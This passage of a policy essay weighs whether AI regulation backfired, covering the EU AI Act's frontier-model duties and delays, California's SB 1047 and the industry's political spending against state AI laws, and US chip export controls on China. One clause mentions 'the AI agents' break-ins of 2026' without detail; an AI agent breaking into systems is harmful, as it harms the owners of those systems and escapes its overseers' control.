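A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

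Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, eighty times the Italian fine. These powers are too new to have much of a record.

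None of the duties forces a developer to train more slowly. They depend on the assumption that companies want European customers, and that a company that has tested and secured a model for Europe will use the same safeguards elsewhere. If companies leave Europe instead, the Commission can no longer make them comply.

### Products that come late to Europe

Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until two months later, after questions from the Irish regulator. In June 2024 Apple postponed its AI features in Europe, and the next month Meta said it would not offer Europe its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

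But these companies were mostly worried about other laws. Google's delay was about privacy. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta's main difficulty was with the GDPR. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply to anyone. Critics of the AI Act need to distinguish between these laws, even though companies that object to European regulation in general have little reason to do so in their public statements. Europeans can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to European law, as they did in June 2026 when an American order took Claude Fable 5 offline.

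GPT-5 is a better test. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, five days after the new duties took effect, and Europeans got it at the same time as everyone else. Models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a developer could gain two years by releasing a model slightly early. Such a deadline should encourage developers to speed up releases, yet OpenAI let it pass. A single release can't rule out this effect, but it suggests that the duties were not a major factor in OpenAI's plans.

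Delay can also improve a product. As Cross-Border Data Forum recounts, the Irish regulator persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later, with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details. The same regulator also took X to court, and X agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. Meta and X could train on other data in the meantime, so these cases are weak evidence about the overall pace of development. The restrictions mainly hurt users, who had to wait, and may have made the models worse in European languages.

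### Steering round the threshold

Developers can keep a capable model under the threshold through distillation or heavier use of inference. The question is whether they use these methods because of the law.

Much of what looks like steering around the threshold is more simply explained by a shortage of chips and the cost of running large models. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. But DeepSeek had few advanced chips, so it had strong reason to economise regardless of EU law. Developers everywhere also want small models because they are cheaper to run. The leading American companies have trained models well above the threshold and have signed a code that applies to them.

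The best evidence that developers are deliberately staying under the law's threshold would be a cluster of models trained with just under 10<sup>25</sup> operations that appeared only after the law. Economists find similar clusters in tax data, where people report incomes just below the point where a higher rate starts. Most leading developers no longer publish how much computation they use, so outsiders could easily miss a cluster of models.

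The law also closes some of the gap. Its preamble counts computation used to generate artificial training data, so a developer that trains a small model on a large one's answers must count the computation used to produce those answers. It does not mention the much larger amount used to train the large model. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users, so a developer that kept a very capable model just under the threshold would still risk that classification. The threshold may well miss dangerous models, and more of them as training becomes more efficient. The rule would then have failed for those models, but it would have backfired only if developers had switched to a more dangerous way of building them.

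### An advantage for large companies

Compliance has fixed costs. A company needs roughly the same lawyers and testing staff whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a small company pays more per customer. There is good evidence that the GDPR had this effect for a time. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15%. They dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising companies.

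The Italian case supports the same conclusion. ADVANT Nctm calls a company's choice of European base "a strategic lever for risk management", and a large developer with good lawyers can use that choice to manage risk better than a start-up can.

For frontier models, though, the argument is weaker, because the threshold exempts nearly all small companies from the strictest duties. If a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour to rent, reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and $17 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. A company that can afford all this can probably afford to test its model too. The burden is real for a developer such as Mistral, in France, which competes at this scale with far less money than its American rivals. Small companies that use AI in hiring or medicine also face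 a real burden, but it comes from the separate rules for high-risk systems.

In the race models, fewer competitors usually mean less risk, so someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe might even welcome a rule that favoured large companies. The loss of competition would still be a harmful side effect.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed an "omnibus", a law that amends other laws, to simplify the AI Act. Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on a version in May 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems used in fields such as employment and policing now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys, those duties begin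 on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

One explanation is counter-mobilisation, in which Europe passed strict rules, businesses fought them and politicians backed down. The other is that the rules could not work yet. The AI Act describes the high-risk duties in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. Two European standards bodies were supposed to finish these by April 2025, 15 months before the duties were due to begin, but missed the deadline and later aimed for the end of 2026. Companies would have had to comply before the detailed requirements were finished. Chappidi and Singh list lack of regulatory guidance, separately from the burden of complying, among the reasons organisations abandon AI systems, so an unclear rule can stop a project that a clear one would allow.

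The length of the delay fits the second explanation. If the standards arrive at the end of 2026, companies will have about 11 months to prepare for the December 2027 date, somewhat less than under the original plan. Legislators also left in force the duties for frontier models, which do not depend on the missing standards. They added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or images of child abuse, which would be odd in a general retreat from regulation.

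But the missing standards don't fully explain the changes. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission already knew the standards were late, yet it refused that month and proposed a delay only in November, after the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had also called for one. The Commission's first version would have started the duties earlier if the standards were ready, but the final law has fixed dates, so companies keep the extra time even if the standards are ready sooner. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) describes the agreement as more than a new timetable, because it substantially changes how the Act applies to industrial AI and to products with their own sector rules. At the same time as the omnibus, the Commission proposed to loosen the GDPR for companies that train AI models,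 although missing standards were not an obstacle there.

The late standards would probably have caused a delay of about this length even without a campaign. A milder law that relied on the same standards would have had the same problem. The campaign explains the concessions to industry and the proposed changes to privacy law better than it explains the delay. Some of this looks like counter-mobilisation, but it targeted a broad set of European rules on data and products. The part of the AI Act that restrains frontier developers barely changed, perhaps because it binds only a handful of companies and most of them had already agreed to comply.

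## California's SB 1047 and the political reaction to state AI laws

California's SB 1047 would have held developers of the largest AI models responsible for catastrophic harm. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Critics say it still backfired by pushing the AI industry into electoral politics and setting off a campaign to stop every state from regulating AI.

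### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, if the computing power cost more than $100 million. At the chip price used above for the EU's threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $174 million. If that price halved, the same training run would cost $87 million and fall outside the bill. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but it could have adjusted the $100 million only for inflation. As chips got cheaper, the law would therefore have exempted increasingly capable models.

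Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, publish a safety plan, and be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Cloud companies had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able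 to cut them off.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model whose training computation cost $200 million, the maximum fines would be $20 million and $60 million, plus any damages.

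The bill was meant to work through this liability. A developer had to take "reasonable care", and a court could consider whether its precautions were worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. If one company improved its safeguards, the others would have a reason to catch up. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it a "commonsense measure" that put into law what large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

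The rules for modified models caused much of the trouble. If someone adapted a covered model using fewer than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the new version was safe. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse, but one that publishes an open-weight model, as Meta did, has no such control. The bill exempted copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty but not from the duty of care.

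### The veto

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democrats in California's delegation to Congress. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

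Newsom gave two main reasons for his veto. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks, whether or not the setting was risky. The bill's threshold did have the first weakness, but the veto left California with no rule for large or small models. Newsom also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in the state, which gave him an economic reason for caution.

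On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of scholars to help design something better. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and some outside verification. State Senator Scott Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, largely on that advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

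### From a ten-year freeze to a federal floor

By then the House of Representatives had already tried to *pre-empt* state AI laws, or override them with federal law. In May 2025 it passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

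President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, set up a task force in the Justice Department solely to challenge those laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that treats laws like Colorado's as pre-empted where they conflict with federal regulation. An order or a policy statement is much weaker than a statute, and the privacy group EPIC disputes that either can override a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

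The pressure still had some effect. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a milder one based on notices to consumers. EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

Utah's case is closer to SB 1047. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", and that the bill then died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia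 won a primary against a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back.

In Congress, proposals to pre-empt state laws became steadily more favorable to the states. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze.

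On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, for developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning this into a "floor" that would let stricter state laws stand.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. No federal law had pre-empted state AI laws by then. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass.

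The argument about a single national standard has continued beyond the moratorium. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says that inconsistent state laws hurt small businesses most and may drive some services out of states where compliance is too difficult. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposes any long freeze on state laws because, as he said at a debate with Schruers, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

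### What the political funds bought

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and other investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were among the main donors. The network supports candidates who want one national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. It raised more than $125 million in 2025 and began 2026 with more than $70 million in the bank, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm in February 2026.

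The clearest test of attack spending was a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a transparency law for frontier developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and by June he was the only candidate it had opposed. On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher, winning about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%.

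Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives good reasons to doubt that the attacks decided the race. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance and Lasher 61%. The day before the vote, it gave Bores 31% and Lasher 68%. Bores's chances had tripled mainly because the rest of the field fell from 29% to 1%, with Bores gaining 21 of those 28 points and Lasher 7.

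The attacks also brought Bores national publicity and more than $19 million from super PACs that favour AI safety, most of it from the Public First network. Much of that money arrived late. Bores may have done better than if Leading the Future had ignored him, but nobody can separate the effects of the $8 million spent against him and the $19 million spent supporting him. The industry also gained little from Lasher's victory. He had promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either AI company.

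Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores, as the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had made of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 by spending more than $40 million against him. This did not deter everyone, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a month after the attacks on Bores began. Leading the Future backed Obernolte in his own primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026), but he later co-wrote a bill with mandatory audits. But if other legislators quietly dropped their bills, there would be little public trace of it.

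In the November midterms, the industry-backed Leading the Future lost most of its competitive races, and the dozens of winners it supported were mostly in safe seats, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A closely linked fund put $4.8 million into the campaign of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, and she lost. Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million donation in September. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both AI networks largely stayed out of general elections, though each had backed primary candidates who won in November.

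These losses are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives' Biggest Night in a Generation* notes that Democrats won Senate seats in five states that Trump had carried by double digits. Most Republicans in close races would have struggled whoever their donors were. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined frontier safety with electricity bills and local building disputes. Guardrails Alliance, a fund that favours regulation, spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who also lost. The swing against Republicans cannot explain his defeat, but one race is not enough to show that the spending caused it.

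### What passed instead

Like SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act focus on the largest developers, but they require much less of them. The table shows the RAISE Act as amended after a deal between the governor and the legislature.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main targets** | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
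| **Safety plan** | Publish it, follow it, and take reasonable care | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| **Shutdown capability** | Required | Not required | Not required |
| **Ban on unreasonably risky releases** | Yes | No | No; the amendments removed it |
| **Independent audit** | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
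| **Maximum fine** | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The biggest loss in going from SB 1047 to SB 53 is the duty of care. A court could have found a developer's plan inadequate under SB 1047, but a developer complies with SB 53 if it publishes a weak plan and follows it. The maximum first fine for a $200 million training run also falls from $20 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million.

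Other provisions of SB 1047 have started to reappear in later legislation. California's SB 813 deals with independent bodies that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 deals with the registration of AI auditors. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits before much of an auditing profession existed, so it may be better to build the profession first. Illinois has passed its own law, SB 315.

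The pending federal bills go further than any of these. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, an order that SB 1047 left to a court. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require a shutdown capability, much as SB 1047 did. Ro Khanna, one of the eight Democrats who opposed SB 1047 alongside Pelosi, now wants to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place. Wiener will join them in the House in January, taking the San Francisco seat that Pelosi is giving up.

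SB 1047 probably led California to pass SB 53 sooner than it would have if Wiener had never proposed the earlier bill. Without SB 1047 there would have been no veto, and so Newsom would have had no reason to commission the scholars' report that SB 53 is based on. If he had signed SB 1047, its main duties would have been stricter than SB 53's and applied about a year earlier, but that difference resulted from the veto rather than from the proposal of the bill. SB 1047's effect on the federal bills is harder to determine, because the AI agents' break-ins of 2026 gave Congress a more urgent reason to act.

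### Do rules at home hand the race to China?

Opponents of state AI laws argue that these laws would put the United States at a disadvantage in its competition with China. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said that the way to win was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal pre-emption.

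*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds only if three things are true:

- Extra speed now produces a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
- Being first adds more to national security than hurried, lightly supervised releases take away.

Abiri's most convincing point is that leads shrink quickly. Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones on a popular ranking by early 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later, so followers pay much less than leaders did. But short leads can also support Cruz's side. If the United States is six months ahead, a rule that delays American developers by three months uses up half the lead, and someone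 who values even a brief lead will object more strongly than if the lead were longer.

How much a law slows AI developers depends on what it requires. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow the kind of plans that leading developers already had, and it is hard to see how that could delay them by months. SB 1047 could have caused longer delays, since it allowed a court to block a release. The trade group that Schruers leads estimates that pre-emption would be worth $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, nearly all of it in tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and concerns how quickly ordinary businesses adopt AI under every kind of state law, so it is weak evidence about frontier research.

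Abiri also claims that good rules often speed up innovation, and credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. The analogy is weak because emission limits created demand for a different kind of car, and publishing a safety plan doesn't do the same for AI models. His argument works as long as the delay is small, so he doesn't need this claim.

On security, Abiri argues that deregulation trades permanent risks for a temporary advantage, because rivals soon get the same dangerous capabilities. "Permanent" fits open-weight models, which nobody can recall, but it is too strong for most other risks, since a legislature can restore a rule it has repealed. Abiri also says that in 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license every generative model in advance, partly to help its companies compete, and settled for the security assessments and content reviews it has now. Both governments therefore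 loosen their rules partly to compete with each other.

The race models suggest another reply to the argument about China. SB 1047 would have bound all the leading American developers, not just the one in front, so the argument is persuasive only to the extent that a Chinese developer is close enough to overtake them all.

### How much of the reaction did SB 1047 cause?

SB 1047 probably influenced whom the industry attacked. The RAISE Act adopted much of its approach, and the RAISE Act's sponsor became Leading the Future's first target. The investors who fought SB 1047 in 2024 also helped fund Leading the Future a year later. But SB 1047 backfired only if it left later restraints on AI developers weaker than they would otherwise have been, and most of the reaction has other explanations.

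Companies had reasons to oppose state regulation apart from SB 1047. Schruers's group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and a company that sells across the country would want one set of rules. Even without the bill, investors would have known what super PACs could do. Fairshake, which counted Andreessen Horowitz among its main backers, had already shown in the 2024 election that an industry could spend heavily against a few politicians and make the rest nervous.

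The federal campaign against state AI laws owes more to the 2024 presidential election than to SB 1047. In July 2024, before the California legislature's final votes on the bill, the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so in his first week in office. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have concentrated on Colorado's law, which deals mainly with discrimination. Colorado's governor signed it in May 2024, months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. An administration that opposed that law would very likely have opposed Utah's bill as well.

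Utah is still the best candidate for a restraint defeated by the political reaction to state AI laws, because Fiefia's bill resembled SB 53 and a White House letter helped to stop it. But there is no public evidence, such as a memo or testimony from the officials who wrote the letter, that the White House objected to Utah's bill because of SB 1047. On the present evidence, SB 1047 failed to become law but helped to produce a weaker law, and the claim that it set back AI regulation elsewhere is unproven.

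## US controls on chip exports to China

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which advanced chips Chinese developers can buy, to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. Critics, including Nvidia, which designs most of those chips, say that the controls have pushed China to do without American technology and that Washington has lost its influence as a result.

### Why chips are a point of control

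Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia designs the leading ones in California, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, points to two further bottlenecks. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the American and Dutch governments have kept those machines out of China since 2019. AI chips also need very fast memory, which Chinese companies cannot yet make in large enough quantities.

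The controls are meant to delay China's best AI systems, since developers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and have to train smaller models. In the race models, slowing a follower this way lowers the risk. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the rules of December 2024 were meant both to delay advanced AI in China and to impair China's own chip industry. These aims can conflict, because a ban on American chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. The controls could therefore delay Chinese AI but strengthen the chip industry they were also meant to impair.

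US controls on chip exports to China do little to slow AI development worldwide. 80,000 Hours notes that American companies are short of chips too, so most of the chips that China cannot buy go to American customers.

### Four years of changing limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. Its first set, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The limits on chips use a measure now called total processing performance (TPP):

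TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 rule covered a chip if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Chinese companies could buy it legally for most of a year.

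In October 2023 BIS dropped its test of how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370 on BIS's measure of total processing performance, just under the 2,400 threshold for chips with its performance per area. The H20 was slow at calculation, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running trained models.

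The Bureau of Industry and Security next turned to the inputs that China needs to make its own chips. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the controls on chipmaking tools and added controls on fast memory. A month later, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out customer checks for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The foundry TSMC had recently discovered that parts it made for another customer had ended up in chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

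President Trump's administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed to let them proceed in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing had lost interest. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that the Chinese government had barred technology companies and state-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips. In December Trump instead offered the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, with a 25% fee for the US government.

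The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that offer into law in January. It replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit. Exporters must show that the sales won't delay chips for any American customer. They can ship China at most half as many units of a product as they ship to US customers, and an independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

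Few of these chips reached China. BIS approved 879,000 in the six months to May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that suppliers had delivered none of the H200s by May, and that a Commerce official said in July deliveries had begun but were very few. In November about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia stopped shipping them that month without giving a reason.

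The latest rule, of 16 November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), suppliers need a licence to sell advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. The 12 million TPP limit equals about 750 H200s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. On the assumptions used earlier for the EU's threshold, 750 H200s would take more than a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

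### Buying ahead of the rules

Chinese companies have repeatedly ordered chips early because they expected a ban, but some of these orders failed because BIS acted before the chips were delivered. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, $1 billion for delivery that year and the rest for 2024. BIS issued its October 2023 rule before most of them were delivered. In the first three months of 2025, according to The Information, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, and the April ban then cut off the supply.

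Chinese companies had more success stockpiling memory. They bought it during the months when newspapers were reporting that the December 2024 restrictions were coming. 80,000 Hours estimates that only about 16% of Huawei's 2026 AI chips use Chinese-made memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggled memory or slower substitutes.

This is anticipatory acceleration, and BIS could have prevented some of it by acting faster. But a stockpile mostly moves purchases forward, and AI companies' needs grow quickly. If a company stores a year's supply of chips at its current rate of use and its needs then triple, the supply will last four months. Chinese companies would also have bought a lot of chips in 2023 and 2025 without any threat of a ban, as companies everywhere did after ChatGPT. The early purchases reduced the effect of the controls for a while, but there is no good evidence that they left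 China with more computing power than it would have had under free trade.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Some chips reach China illegally. 80,000 Hours describes one network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth, replacing Nvidia's labels with a made-up brand name. Chinese companies have also looked for products that the rules only just allow. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. These cards are less powerful than the H200 and need no special permission.

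Renting chips abroad matters more than smuggling them. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). BIS had required licences since 2023 for sales to Chinese-owned companies wherever they were, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from someone else. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on about 300 rented servers, and planned to fly home with the result.

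Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers had built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which BIS bans from export to China (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes the evidence as numerical patterns in the models' published weights. If the method is sound, it identifies the chips but not their location, so it can't show whether they were smuggled into China or rented abroad.

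This evasion shows that the controls don't stop every chip. It would be a backfire only if Chinese companies got more computing power through these channels than they would have bought openly, which is very hard to believe. The black-market price suggests they got less. By the end of October 2026, according to CNA's source, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. Buyers wouldn't pay that much for something they could easily get elsewhere. Some of the rise comes from growing demand and Beijing's own limits on imports, so the price doesn't reflect the American rules alone.

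Enforcement also seems to work when it is tried. Malaysia began to require export permits after Washington threatened to restrict its supply, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Rented chips have an advantage for Washington because the owner of a data centre in Johor can end a contract, while nobody can take back a chip that is already in China. Under the new rule, data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. The rule's limit applies to computing power at one site or at linked sites, so a developer may try to rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected companies.

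### Huawei and the Chinese chip industry

The strongest argument that the controls backfire is that they push China to develop its own chips. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's products and software, and Huawei had trouble finding customers. The controls removed that competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, Chinese firms have worked harder on their own AI chips since the first bans, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has made significant progress. By the same account, American officials came to see H200 sales as a way to slow China's drive for independence.

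Share prices moved in line with this argument after the November 2026 rule. Semiconductor Manufacturing International (SMIC), which makes Huawei's chips, rose by as much as 9% the next day, while the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI companies and help Chinese chipmakers, so it could advance one of Washington's aims at the expense of the other. But this is a single event, of the kind Norman and Schlenker avoided, and Trump and Xi Jinping met the same week, which may also have affected prices.

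Some of the growth in Chinese chipmaking would have happened without the controls. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015. Huawei launched its first Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019, before the US restricted AI chips, though American sanctions on Huawei began in 2019. The controls very likely increased the effort, since a government that cannot rely on imports has more reason to subsidise domestic chipmakers, but nobody has a convincing estimate of how much they added.

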